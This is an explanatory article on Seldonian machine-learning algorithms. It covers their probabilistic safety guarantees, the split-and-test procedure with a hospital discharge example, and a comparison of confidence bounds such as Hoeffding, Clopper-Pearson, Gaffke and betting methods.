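# Seldonian algorithms and high-confidence safety constraints in machine learning

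## What does a Seldonian algorithm promise?

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that limits how often it returns a model that behaves badly. The user defines the bad behavior, such as a diagnostic model missing too many tumors or a hiring model underrating women, and picks the largest acceptable probability of failure. The algorithm returns a model only when the data give enough evidence that it stays within the user's limit. Otherwise, it returns the message "No Solution Found". Researchers have tried the idea on predicting students' grades, adjusting insulin doses in simulation and, more recently, training language models.

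Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's robots obey Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being, and the laws do not account for probability. Philip Thomas, the University of Massachusetts Amherst computer scientist who leads this work, explained the name in the university's press release *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*. He said that robots that must be certain of doing no harm end up unable to act, and that Seldon's solution is to reason about safety in probabilities.

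The work began with policies, which are rules for making a sequence of decisions, such as how much insulin to inject before each meal. Trying out a new policy can be expensive or dangerous, so it helps to judge it from records made under an old one. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed a way to compute a cautious low estimate of a new policy's performance without running it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same three authors and from the same year, describes a learning algorithm with a guarantee of this kind. The user picks a minimum performance and a probability δ (delta), and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ. The evaluation problem is also one of the two subjects of Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), written under Andrew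 Barto.

In that early work, "bad" could only mean low performance, but the general framework lets the user define it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a preprint by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), set out the framework with one algorithm for predicting numbers and one for choosing policies. The version usually cited, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), appeared in *Science*. It added an algorithm for classification and credited the 2015 policy work with starting this line of research.

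### Why a penalty is not enough

Ordinary machine learning starts from a set Θ of possible models and a function f that scores them. The algorithm looks for the model θ with the highest score:

θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over θ in Θ.

For a model that predicts numbers, f is often the negative of the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values. The algorithm can only estimate f from data.

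This approach does not rule out behavior that nobody wants. Thomas and colleagues show this with a made-up hiring problem. Applicants fall into two groups of equal size. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with the same spread in each, and a résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise. The model uses the score but not the group. The straight line that best predicts aptitude is two-thirds of the résumé score. It therefore underrates an average member of group A by a third of a point, predicting 2/3 instead of 1, and overrates an average member of group B by the same amount, predicting −2/3 instead of −1. Across 10,000 simulated training sets of 1,000 applicants each, the gap between the groups' errors averaged 0.67, on a scale where aptitudes mostly lie between −3 and 3. More data would not help, because even the most accurate line produces this gap.

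The usual fix is to add a penalty. The designer subtracts λ (lambda) times the size of the gap from the score, where the weight λ sets how much the gap counts against accuracy. A manager may know that a gap of more than 0.1 is unacceptable but not which λ will enforce that limit, since the answer depends on how accuracy and the gap trade off in that particular population. Thomas and colleagues report a value of about 4.9 for their example, which they found by simulating many training sets from a population they had invented. A real user has only one training set and can't find λ this way. In the 2017 preprint, they consider a user whose λ is off by a factor of two. Half the right weight leaves the gap well above 0.1, and double the right weight makes the predictions needlessly inaccurate.

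Even with a well-chosen λ, the penalty acts on the gap in the training data, which in a small data set can be zero by luck while the true gap is large. So the user cannot tell from λ how badly the trained model will behave or how often training will produce a bad one. In the 2019 paper's simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, the comparison algorithm had an objective that penalized low blood sugar, but it still often proposed dosing policies that made low blood sugar more common.

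One could instead remove the unsafe models from Θ before training. That works if someone knows which models are unsafe, but nobody can tell from a neural network's weights whether the robot it controls will hurt someone.

### The Seldonian optimization problem

Thomas and colleagues change what the search is over. The designer looks for a good algorithm, where ordinary machine learning looks for a good model:

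maximize f(a) over algorithms a, subject to Pr(g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ_i for each constraint i = 1, …, n.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that decides which emergency patients can go home. A decision is harmful if it sends home someone who needed to be admitted, and the hospital will accept harmful decisions in at most 5% of cases.

D is the whole set of past patient records used for training. It is random because records from a different month would have covered different patients. The algorithm a is the entire procedure that turns records into a model, and a(D) is the resulting model. Since D is random, a(D) is random too.

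The behavioral constraint is a function g that measures bad behavior, and any value above zero is unacceptable. Here g(θ) is the share of model θ's decisions that are harmful, minus 0.05. A model with 3% harmful decisions has g = −0.02 and is acceptable, while one with 8% has g = 0.03 and is not. The hospital writes this formula without knowing the value of g for any model.

δ is the largest probability with which the algorithm may return a model that breaks the constraint. With δ = 0.05 the requirement becomes Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 0.95.

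The primary objective f now scores algorithms, for instance by the average accuracy of their models across possible data sets. Finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, and the definition does not require it. An algorithm is Seldonian if it meets the probability constraints while optimizing for f.

Each constraint has its own δ_i. If the hospital adds a limit on needless admissions, also with δ = 0.05, the probability that the returned model breaks at least one of the two limits can reach 0.10. A user who wants both limits to hold at once with 95% probability can combine them into a single g that is positive whenever the model breaks either limit.

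These requirements deliberately make the algorithm harder to design. It has to satisfy the constraint for definitions of g that its designer has never seen, on data from an unknown distribution. Thomas and colleagues call this shifting the burden from the user to the designer. They argue that users are often doctors, scientists or business people with no training in statistics. According to the project's website, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, researchers should look for faults in the design of a misbehaving algorithm before they blame the person who applied it. The user still has to define what is undesirable, and the guarantee does not cover harms that nobody specified.

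### The two five percents

In the hospital example 5% appears twice, and the two figures have little to do with each other.

The 5% in g is an average over patients. If a finished model were used on a very large number of patients, its share of harmful decisions would settle at some rate. That rate is a fixed property of the model, even if nobody knows it.

δ is a probability over data sets. Imagine 1,000 hospitals that serve the same kind of patients. Each gathers its own records and runs the same algorithm. The records differ by chance, and so do the models. If the algorithm is Seldonian with δ = 0.05, then on average at most 50 of the 1,000 hospitals end up with a model that harms more than 5% of patients. The count runs over all 1,000, including those where the algorithm returns nothing, so δ is not the share of returned models that are unsafe. Nor does it limit the damage in the unlucky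 hospitals, where the harm rate might be 6% or 60%.

δ and the limit inside g can also differ widely. In a tumor example from Thomas and colleagues, the limit is a miss rate of 0.1%, and the user sets δ separately.

The Seldonian constraint applies to a(D), the model the algorithm returns after all selection is finished. It doesn't require a 95% probability that a particular model is safe, because a particular model either meets the limit or doesn't. If the algorithm could instead choose freely among all models that the data suggest are safe at 95% confidence, its chance of returning an unsafe one could be well above 5%. Suppose Θ contains twenty unsafe models and each has a 5% chance of looking safe by luck. The probability that at least one looks safe can then be as high as 100%, and if that model also scores well on f, the algorithm will choose it.

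Other methods guarantee a limit on the average instead. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) presents one such method, compares its limit on expected loss with the Seldonian limit, and concludes that neither is strictly stronger. In the hospital example, an average harm rate of 5% across data sets could mean no harm in nine runs out of ten and a 50% harm rate in the tenth. A Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 could not behave this way, because 10% of its runs would break the limit. But it could have a harm rate of 5% in 95 runs out of 100 and 100% in the other five, for an average of 9.75%. Someone who worries mainly about total harm over many deployments might reasonably prefer the limit on the average.

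### What a sample can establish

The hospital can't observe a model's harm rate on all future patients, so it has to estimate the rate from a sample. A few statistical terms describe how reliable that estimate is.

The standard assumption is that the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that one patient's record carries no information about another's once the population is known. Identically distributed means that all the records come from the same population. The guarantee applies to future patients from that population too.

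If we record each harmful decision as 1 and every other decision as 0, the mean over the whole population is the true harm rate, and the mean over a sample is an estimate of it. The variance is the average squared distance of the individual numbers from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the same spread in the original units. The sample mean varies much less than the individual numbers do. Its standard deviation is theirs divided by the square root of the sample size, so a sample four times as large makes the estimate twice as precise.

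An upper confidence bound adds a margin to the sample mean, large enough that the result is at least the true mean with probability 1 − δ or more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses the margin from Student's t-test, a textbook method. This margin is the sample standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, times about 1.65 when δ is 0.05 and the sample is large. Suppose one hospital's model makes 30 harmful decisions in 1,000 cases that played no part in choosing it. The estimate is 3% and the bound is about 3.9%, which is under the limit. If a second hospital's model makes 3 harmful decisions in 100 such cases, the estimate is again 3%, but the bound is about 5.8%, which is over the limit. The second model may be just as good, but the hospital would need more cases to show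 it.

The t-test margin is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, this is nearly true for large samples, but it is a rough approximation with three harmful decisions in a hundred. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on reasonable but false assumptions like this one. The probability that such an algorithm returns a bad model is at most approximately δ. A strictly Seldonian algorithm needs a bound such as Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of outcomes within a known range but tends to require much more data.

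Thomas and colleagues defend the weaker, quasi-Seldonian algorithms as practical, and point out that high-risk medical research relies on the same approximations. They also want designers to state the false assumptions openly. A designer may not call a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it is only for problems where the sample mean is exactly normally distributed, since real problems are hardly ever like that.

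### Why the algorithm must be free to return nothing

The hospital with 100 cases shows why a Seldonian algorithm must be allowed to return "No Solution Found". If it always had to return a model, it would sometimes return one without enough evidence that the model met the user's constraints. The constraints may also be impossible to satisfy together. For example, several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, however much data is available.

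Formally, the designer adds "No Solution Found" to the set Θ and stipulates that g is at most zero for it. This makes sense when the hospital can keep using its existing way of making decisions, but it is a convention and isn't based on evidence about that existing practice. If the doctors currently send home 12% of patients wrongly, a run that returns "No Solution Found" leaves that rate unchanged and still counts as a success. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be viable when there is no fallback and a new decision rule is needed immediately.

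Under this convention, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies every constraint at every δ, because it never returns a bad model. Such an algorithm is Seldonian but useless, and only the primary objective f penalizes it, by giving it a low score for never returning a model. A designer therefore has to find an algorithm that returns "No Solution Found" less often while keeping the same limit on bad models.

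## How does the algorithm decide whether to return a model?

A Seldonian algorithm usually decides with a test at the end of training. It sets aside part of the data, chooses a model using the rest, and returns that model only if the unused data show that it meets the user's limit. Thomas and colleagues designed their 2019 regression algorithm this way, and Chittepu and colleagues later did the same for language models. Other designs are possible, and UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the group behind the framework, warns readers not to mistake this procedure for the whole class.

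### Split, select, test

For a single constraint g, the procedure looks like this:

```
train(D, f, g, δ):
    split D into candidate data D1 and safety data D2
    θc = select_candidate(D1, f, g, δ, size of D2)
    U  = upper confidence bound on g(θc), from D2, at level 1 − δ
    if U ≤ 0: return θc
    otherwise: return No Solution Found
```

The algorithm uses the candidate data only to choose a model and the safety data only to test it. Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data as candidate data and 80% as safety data. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, another page of the tutorial, uses a 40/60 split, which it calls arbitrary.

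In the hospital example, the limit on harmful decisions is 5% and δ = 0.05. If the hospital's records show which patients needed admission, the algorithm can test a candidate model by applying it to every patient in the safety data. The share of patients the model would have wrongly sent home, minus 0.05, is an estimate of g. According to UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, the same method works for other undesirable outcomes, as long as the user can label them and set a maximum rate for them.

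The algorithm then needs an upper bound on the true harm rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for m independent outcomes that all lie in a range of width b:

bound = sample mean + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The hospital records each outcome as 0 or 1, so b is 1. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 safety cases, the margin after the plus sign is 0.039. If the candidate makes 30 harmful decisions in those cases, the bound is 0.03 + 0.039 = 0.069. This exceeds the limit of 0.05 by 0.019, so U is 0.019 and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". A candidate would need 11 or fewer harmful decisions to pass.

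Now suppose the hospital has 10,000 safety cases and the candidate makes 300 harmful decisions. The observed rate is still 3%, but the margin shrinks to 0.012 and the bound falls to 0.042. U is −0.008, so the algorithm returns the model. With the t-test's narrower margin, 1,000 cases were enough.

### Why an unsafe candidate rarely passes

The proof that this procedure is Seldonian assumes that the two parts of the data are independent. It also assumes that, for any one model chosen without looking at the safety data, U falls below the true value of g with probability at most δ.

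Suppose we already know the candidate data. Candidate selection has then settled on one particular model θc, and only the safety data are still random. If θc is safe, returning it breaks no limit. If θc is unsafe, g(θc) is above zero, and the algorithm returns the model only if U is zero or less. That can happen only if U has fallen below the true value g(θc). Therefore

Pr(U ≤ 0 | D1) ≤ Pr(U < g(θc) | D1) ≤ δ.

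The probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe model is at most δ whatever the candidate data were, so it is also at most δ on average over all possible candidate data. According to the *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* website, researchers have also produced machine-checked proofs of such guarantees.

The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm picks its candidate, so the guarantee is the same whether candidate selection trains a neural network, follows a doctor's hunch, or uses a penalty with a badly chosen weight λ. Thomas and colleagues include a version of their regression algorithm with a penalty that reduces the gap between groups, because without one, and with plenty of data, the algorithm tends to choose models whose gap is only just within the limit. If λ is too small to keep the gap within the limit, the safety test will still reject the model in most cases.

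The proof applies only if the safety data are independent of the model being tested. This independence is easily lost, for example when the same patient appears in both parts of the data or when an analyst studies the safety data before deciding what kind of model to train.

The proof also shows that the actual failure rate depends on candidate selection, because the algorithm returns an unsafe model only if it first selects one and then wrongly passes it. If 20% of candidates are unsafe and each passes with probability 5%, only 1% of runs return an unsafe model. But when most candidates are unsafe, a large share of the returned models can be unsafe even though the failure rate stays within δ. Suppose 90% of candidates are unsafe and 5% of those pass, while half of the safe candidates pass. Then 4.5% of all runs return an unsafe model and 5% return a safe one, so nearly half of the returned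 models are unsafe.

### Why only one model takes the test

The algorithm tests only one model on the safety data because testing several can make it more likely to return an unsafe one. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with two policies in their 2015 paper on policy improvement. Suppose an algorithm tests both on all of the data and returns one that passes. If both are unsafe, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If no data set lets both pass, the algorithm could return an unsafe policy in 10% of runs, twice what the user allowed. With the twenty unsafe models from the earlier example, the figure could reach 100%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

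One remedy is to test each model more strictly. With twenty models, the algorithm could test each one at δ/20, which brings the total chance of passing an unsafe model back to δ or less and widens Hoeffding's margin by a factor of about 1.4. But even a straight line with an adjustable slope gives infinitely many models, and dividing δ equally among them would leave zero for each. Splitting the data avoids this problem. The algorithm can compare any number of models on the candidate data because it tests only the one it selects on the safety data.

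For the same reason, the safety data can be used for only one test. If the hospital gets "No Solution Found", trains a different model and tests it on the same 1,000 cases, it gives a second model a chance to pass by luck. UMass Amherst's tutorial therefore requires entirely new safety data for the next attempt.

Old test data can also influence a later candidate indirectly. The 2015 paper describes an algorithm called Daedalus, which runs an approved policy, collects new data under it, and then looks for another improvement. Daedalus discards its safety data each time it adopts a new policy. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps them so that later tests have more data. But the old safety data helped determine which policy to run, and that policy produced some of the data used to choose the next candidate. The candidate is therefore not independent of the old safety data, which Daedalus2 includes when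 testing it.

Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2 anyway. They expect the bias to be small, and they expect their strictest bound to be conservative enough to far outweigh it. They tested Daedalus2 on two simulated control problems and on choosing advertisements for website visitors, allowing it to wrongly approve a policy up to 5% of the time. It did so less than 0.6% of the time on one control problem and never on the other two problems. However, the advertising result comes from only ten trials, and good results on three problems can't replace the lost proof.

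*SNPL* (2025) presents a more recent method that uses the whole data set both to learn a policy and to certify it, instead of splitting the data. The paper argues that splitting the data or correcting for many tests often makes the choice of policy unstable or leaves too little statistical power to approve a good one. Its method relies on algorithmic stability, which means that a small change in the data hardly changes the algorithm's choice. The choice therefore depends little on the particular sample, which keeps the bias from using the data twice small enough to account for. The paper reports a test on a real application, personalizing the delivery of text messages.

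### Choosing a candidate that will pass

The safety test protects the user from a bad candidate, but if the candidate fails, the user gets no new model. This often happens when the algorithm just picks the model with the best score on the candidate data. In the hiring example, the most accurate line has a gap of 0.67 between the groups, so it would almost never pass a test with a limit of 0.1.

Candidate selection therefore looks for the best-scoring model among those that it predicts will pass. The algorithm already knows which bound the safety test will use and how many safety cases there are. It doesn't know the outcomes in the safety data, so it uses the outcomes in the candidate data as a stand-in. In the tutorial's version, which uses the t-test, a model θ qualifies if

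mean + 2 · t · (standard deviation / √|D2|) ≤ 0.

The mean and standard deviation come from the individual estimates of g(θ) in the candidate data. |D2| is the number of cases in the safety data, and t is the t-test's multiplier, about 1.65 for the hospital. The safety test uses the same formula without the factor of 2, and takes the mean and standard deviation from the safety data.

The factor of 2 is there because the plain prediction tends to be too optimistic. The search compares many models on the same candidate data, so it favors models that look safe partly by luck. This overfitting again comes from multiple comparisons, but here it leads to more failed tests rather than more unsafe models. The tutorial finds the plain prediction good enough when the score and the constraint favor the same models. When they conflict, the best-scoring model that qualifies usually does so only narrowly,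 and a little bad luck in the safety data is enough to make it fail the test.

Suppose the hospital has 2,500 candidate records and 10,000 safety records and uses Hoeffding's bound. To pass the safety test, a model's observed harm rate must be below about 3.8%. If candidate selection used the same cutoff, it might choose a model with a rate of 3.7% on the candidate data. If luck had lowered that rate by half a percentage point, the model would show 4.2% on the safety data, its bound would be 5.4%, and it would fail. If candidate selection doubles the margin, only models below about 2.55% qualify. A model at 2.5% could then show 3% on the safety data and still pass, with a bound of 4.2%.

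An exercise in UMass Amherst's *Coding Environment Setup* contains this conflict. The algorithm fits a line to 5,000 points for which the best possible line has a mean squared error of 1, but the user asks for an error between 1.25 and 2, with δ = 0.1 for each limit. The search minimizes the error, so it moves toward the lower limit of 1.25. With 3,000 safety points, the line it chooses would have an error on the candidate data of about 1.29 without the doubling and about 1.34 with it. By a rough calculation, the doubling raises the chance of passing the safety test from about one half to about four fifths, but makes the line slightly less accurate.

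The number 2 has no theoretical justification. UMass Amherst's tutorial calls it a "hack" and lists a more principled prediction as an open problem. The correction also differs between versions of the work. In the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues widened the predicted Hoeffding margin by a factor of √2. The corresponding formula in the 2019 supplement has no widening, although its caption still describes the prediction as conservative. The choice of correction doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends only on the safety test, but it can change how often the algorithm returns a model.

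### How the search stays among models likely to pass

Many search methods can only look for a high score and cannot obey a separate rule about which models qualify. Powell's method, which UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* uses, is one of them. Designers get around this by building the rule into the score. The 2015 policy paper does so with an objective that has two cases. The user there wants a policy whose performance is at least some minimum ρ_min, and high performance is good, so the safety test computes a lower confidence bound. The search gives each policy π this score:

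- the predicted performance of π, if the predicted lower bound is at least ρ_min;
- the predicted lower bound itself, otherwise.

For policies predicted to fail the safety test, the score depends only on the predicted lower bound, so raising the score leads the search toward policies that can pass. If every failing policy got the same very low score, the search would have no such guidance. Policies predicted to pass are scored on performance instead. If the search finds none, the algorithm still runs the safety test on the policy with the highest predicted lower bound.

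The 2019 regression algorithm uses the same idea but scores lines by error instead of performance. A line that is expected to pass gets its mean squared error as its score, and lower scores are better. A line that is expected to fail gets b² plus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds the limit. Because b is the largest possible prediction error, no mean squared error can exceed b², so every line expected to fail scores worse than every line expected to pass.

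The designer chooses where the search starts. In one example from Seldonian ML, it starts from the model that ordinary training would produce without constraints.

These searches take more computation than ordinary training. Thomas and colleagues had no trouble with this in their 2019 experiments but say it could become a concern with very large data sets.

### Staying close to the existing policy

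The 2015 paper does not double the margin. It deals with overfitting by limiting how far a candidate can move from the policy already in use. The algorithm mixes a new policy π with the existing policy π₀:

mixed policy = α π + (1 − α) π₀, with α between 0 and 1.

If the existing policy chooses some action 40% of the time and α is 0.5, the mixed policy chooses that action between 20% and 70% of the time, whatever π is. A small α leaves little room for policies that look excellent by luck, but it also rules out policies that really are much better.

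The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, a standard way of checking for overfitting. It divides the candidate data into up to 20 parts. For each value of α, it searches for the best mixed policy using all parts but one, uses the two-case objective to score the result on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. It keeps the α with the highest average score, then searches again using all the candidate data. None of this uses the safety data, so the proof still holds.

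Cross-validation can help a lot when data are scarce. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the algorithm with the strictest bound needed 900 recorded attempts to find its first improvement. Thomas and colleagues say that cross-validation cut this to 400, though they do not show the results behind that figure. They used it only until the first improvement, because it takes much more computation and helped little after that.

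### Several constraints at once

Suppose the hospital adds a second limit, allowing the model to admit patients needlessly in at most 20% of cases. The algorithm still picks a single candidate, but the safety test now computes a bound for each limit, and the candidate must pass on both. Unlike with the twenty models above, the user doesn't need to make each test stricter.

Suppose both limits have δ = 0.05. A candidate that sends too many patients home wrongly passes only if the first test makes a mistake, which happens with probability at most 5%. A candidate that admits too many patients needlessly passes only if the second test makes a mistake, also with probability at most 5%. A candidate that does both passes only if both tests make mistakes, which can't be more likely than either mistake alone. So a candidate that breaks one or both limits has at most a 5% chance of being returned.

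The same argument applies to any number of constraints, each with its own δ. A candidate that breaks constraint i can be returned only if it passes test i, which happens with probability at most δ_i. The chance of returning a model that breaks at least one constraint is therefore at most the largest δ_i. If the hospital sets δ to 0.01 for wrongful discharges and 0.05 for needless admissions, at most 5% of runs return a model that breaks either limit, and at most 1% return one that breaks the limit on wrongful discharges.

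Testing many models once each increases the chance of returning an unsafe one, because only one has to pass by luck. Requiring a single model to pass many tests does not add to this risk, since the algorithm rejects the model if it fails any of them.

The general definition of a Seldonian algorithm would allow up to a 10% chance of returning a model that breaks at least one of the two limits. The split-and-test design keeps that chance to at most 5%, because any candidate that breaks a limit passes the safety test with probability at most 5%. A user of this design therefore doesn't need to merge the two limits into a single constraint. Dividing δ can still be necessary within one constraint if it combines several quantities that the algorithm estimates separately.

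Extra constraints make it harder for a good model to pass every test. If a safe model has a 10% chance of failing each of five tests, its chance of failing at least one can be as high as 50%. Candidate selection has to allow for this by choosing a model predicted to pass all five, which may mean accepting a lower score on f.

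## How does the choice of confidence bound change the verdict?

With 30 harmful decisions in 1,000 safety cases and δ = 0.05, the hospital's model fails the 5% limit under Hoeffding's inequality but passes under Student's t-test for the same patients.

Hoeffding's bound has guaranteed coverage, meaning that its error probability stays within δ at every sample size. The t bound meets this limit only approximately. Bounds with guaranteed coverage also differ a great deal from one another, because some use more of the information in the sample than others.

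### Bounds for any outcome within a known range

Hoeffding's bound uses only the mean of the observed outcomes, so its margin must be wide enough for the worst case, in which half the outcomes lie at each end of the range. A harm that occurs in 3% of cases has a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.25 in the worst case, but the margin is just as wide. The bound requires the outcomes to be independent, but they needn't all come from the same distribution.

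Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound does use the variance. With s for the sample standard deviation, and m outcomes in a range of width b as before, it is

bound = sample mean + s √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) explains that this bound combines an older inequality, which requires the true variance, with a confidence bound on that variance. Either step can fail, so the two must share δ, which is why the formula contains 2/δ. For the hospital, the middle term is 0.015 and the last is 0.009, so the bound is 0.053 and the model still narrowly fails.

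The last term shrinks quickly as data accumulate but is large in small samples. For 3 harms in 100 cases, the empirical Bernstein bound is 16.4%, which is worse than Hoeffding's 15.2%. At δ = 0.05, the middle term alone is 1.65 times the t-test's margin, however large the sample.

Anderson's bound, from 1969, uses every value in the sample. Sort the outcomes from z₁ to z_m and let z_{m+1} be the top of the range. Then

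bound = z_{m+1} − Σ (z_{i+1} − z_i) · max(0, i/m − β), summed over i = 1, …, m,

where β can be √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)) or a slightly smaller number found by simulation. In effect, the formula takes the fraction β of cases with the lowest outcomes and moves them all to the worst possible value. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, proved that the result is never looser than Hoeffding's bound at the usual confidence levels. It can be much tighter. If every outcome lies in the upper half of the range, moving a case to the top adds at most half as much, so the margin is at most half of Hoeffding's.

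This benefit almost disappears when harms are rare. Most patients have an outcome of 0, the bottom of the range, and β is 3.9%, so Anderson's method treats about 39 unharmed patients in every 1,000 as harmed. Adding the 30 real harms gives 69 in 1,000, the same as Hoeffding. In their 2015 paper on policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues point out that Anderson's bound requires identically distributed outcomes, while Hoeffding's and Maurer and Pontil's require only independence.

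### The exact binomial bound

When every outcome is a yes or a no, there is no need to allow for other distributions. If the cases are independent and share one harm rate p, the number of harms follows the binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson bound uses that fact directly. After k harms in m cases, the bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(m, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(m−j) = δ, summed over j = 0, …, k.

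The left side is the probability of seeing k harms or fewer. For 30 harms in 1,000 cases, the solution is p = 0.040. If the true rate were any higher, 30 or fewer harms would occur in less than 5% of samples. The bound has guaranteed coverage and is only about a tenth of a percentage point above the t bound.

It doesn't apply to outcomes between 0 and 1, such as a score for how badly each patient was hurt. Those need one of the more general bounds.

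### Student's t and the bootstrap

The t bound needs no known range, but it does assume a normally distributed sample mean.

The bootstrap avoids that assumption by using the sample as a stand-in for the population. The version in the 2015 paper on policy improvement, called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), draws 2,000 new samples from the original one, with replacement, and computes the mean of each. A simple bootstrap would take the 95th percentile of these means as the upper bound. BCa adjusts the percentile, which for an upper bound becomes

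Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) ).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and z is its 1 − δ quantile, 1.645 here. The bias correction z₀ depends on how many of the 2,000 means fall below the original mean. The acceleration a measures skewness, which the algorithm estimates by leaving out one observation at a time. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula gives the 95th percentile.

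BCa can follow a skewed distribution better than the t-test can, but it has no guarantee at any finite sample size. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that both methods can have error rates above δ.

### Tighter bounds with a guarantee

For a long time, a user with a small sample had to choose between a loose bound with a guarantee and a tight one without. Phan and colleagues set out to narrow the gap. Their method begins with a rule T that ranks all possible samples, for instance by their mean. To bound the true mean from an observed sample x, a computer repeats the following steps many times:

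1. Draw m random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them. They stand for the unknown positions of the observations within the population.
2. Among all samples that T ranks no higher than x, find the one that implies the largest population mean, given those positions.
3. Record that mean.

The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded means. Phan and colleagues prove that it has guaranteed coverage for every choice of T. If T ranks samples by Anderson's bound, the new bound is never looser than Anderson's. If outcomes are 0 or 1 and T is the sample mean, the method reproduces the exact binomial bound. Computing the bound takes a few seconds with 50 observations and 10,000 repetitions.

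*Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (Phan and Learned-Miller, 2026) extends the idea of ranking. For any ranking rule, it defines the best valid bound consistent with that rule. Hoeffding's bound ranks samples by their mean, so the best bound for that ranking is never worse than Hoeffding's. The same construction can turn an invalid bound, such as Student's t, into a valid one that ranks samples the same way. Computing such a bound exactly is hard, but the paper gives a conservative approximation for outcomes between 0 and 1.

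An older method, which Gaffke proposed in 2005, is simpler and very tight. To get an upper bound, it adds one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome to the sample of m cases. It then repeatedly averages the m + 1 outcomes, each time with new random weights drawn uniformly from all sets of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these averages. For yes-or-no outcomes this is exactly the Clopper–Pearson bound, but the method also works for severity scores.

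Phan and Learned-Miller still called Gaffke's bound unproven in July 2026. But *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026), from the same month, states a theorem by Vlassis and Thomas that the bound is valid for independent outcomes, and *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) also credits them with the proof. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) gives a general proof for a different test of the mean, which Gaffke had also left without one.

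"Inadmissible" means that some other valid interval is never worse and sometimes better. Any such interval must rank samples differently from Gaffke's bound, because *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) proves that no valid bound with the same ranking can beat it. The paper also warns that if the cases have different means, the theorem doesn't cover their average. If the safety data contain 500 patients from each of two hospitals with different harm rates, Gaffke's upper bound is sure to cover only the lower rate.

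### Betting against the limit

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas took another route, which Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, describe and improve. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the harm rate is below the hospital's limit of 5%. After each case, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(0.05 − X),

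where X is 1 for a harmful decision and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing X. If the true harm rate is 5% or more, no choice of λ makes money on average. The expected wealth at the end is then at most 1, and the probability of ending with 20 or more is at most 1/20. So if the gambler does reach 20, which is 1/δ, the algorithm can pass the model.

With λ = 0.4, each harmless case multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.02 and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.62. After 970 harmless and 30 harmful cases, the gambler has about 130 units and the model passes. With λ = 0.8, the same cases leave less than 0.01 units and the model fails. The guarantee holds for either bet, but a badly sized bet makes poor use of the data. For a one-sided test, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's rule sets λ to √(2 ln(1/δ) / (m v)), where v is a running estimate of the variance. For the hospital,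 that is about 0.45.

Later researchers have looked for better ways to size the bets. In *STaR-Bets* (2025), Vorácek and Orabona adjust the bet after every case based on how much the gambler still has to win and how many cases remain. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas argue that this rewards samples in which the gambler reaches the target early, even if the evidence later weakens. They instead size their bets to imitate the best possible test at the end of the sample. They prove that, for independent, identically distributed data, their interval becomes as narrow as the one from the usual normal approximation when the sample is large, while keeping its guarantee at every sample size.

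In their simulations, the new method gave narrower intervals than STaR-Bets for every distribution they tried, once the sample was large enough, and was competitive with Gaffke's. A version that also draws a random number at the end beat both. That version would be awkward in a safety test, because the same data could produce a pass or a fail depending on the draw, and a user who got a fail might be tempted to draw again.

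Betting also works when the cases aren't independent, as long as the expected outcome of the next case stays the same whatever happened before. Gaffke's theorem requires independence.

The table applies these bounds to the hospital's 1,000 cases. The last column gives the largest number of harmful decisions a model could make and still pass the 5% limit.

| Bound | Guaranteed coverage | Bound after 30 harms | Verdict | Most harms that pass |
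|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | yes | 0.069 | fail | 11 |
| Anderson | yes | 0.069 | fail | 11 |
| Empirical Bernstein | yes | 0.053 | fail | 27 |
| Betting with λ = 0.4 | yes | 0.045 | pass | 33 |
| Exact binomial, Gaffke | yes | 0.040 | pass | 38 |
| Student's t | no | 0.039 | pass | 39 |

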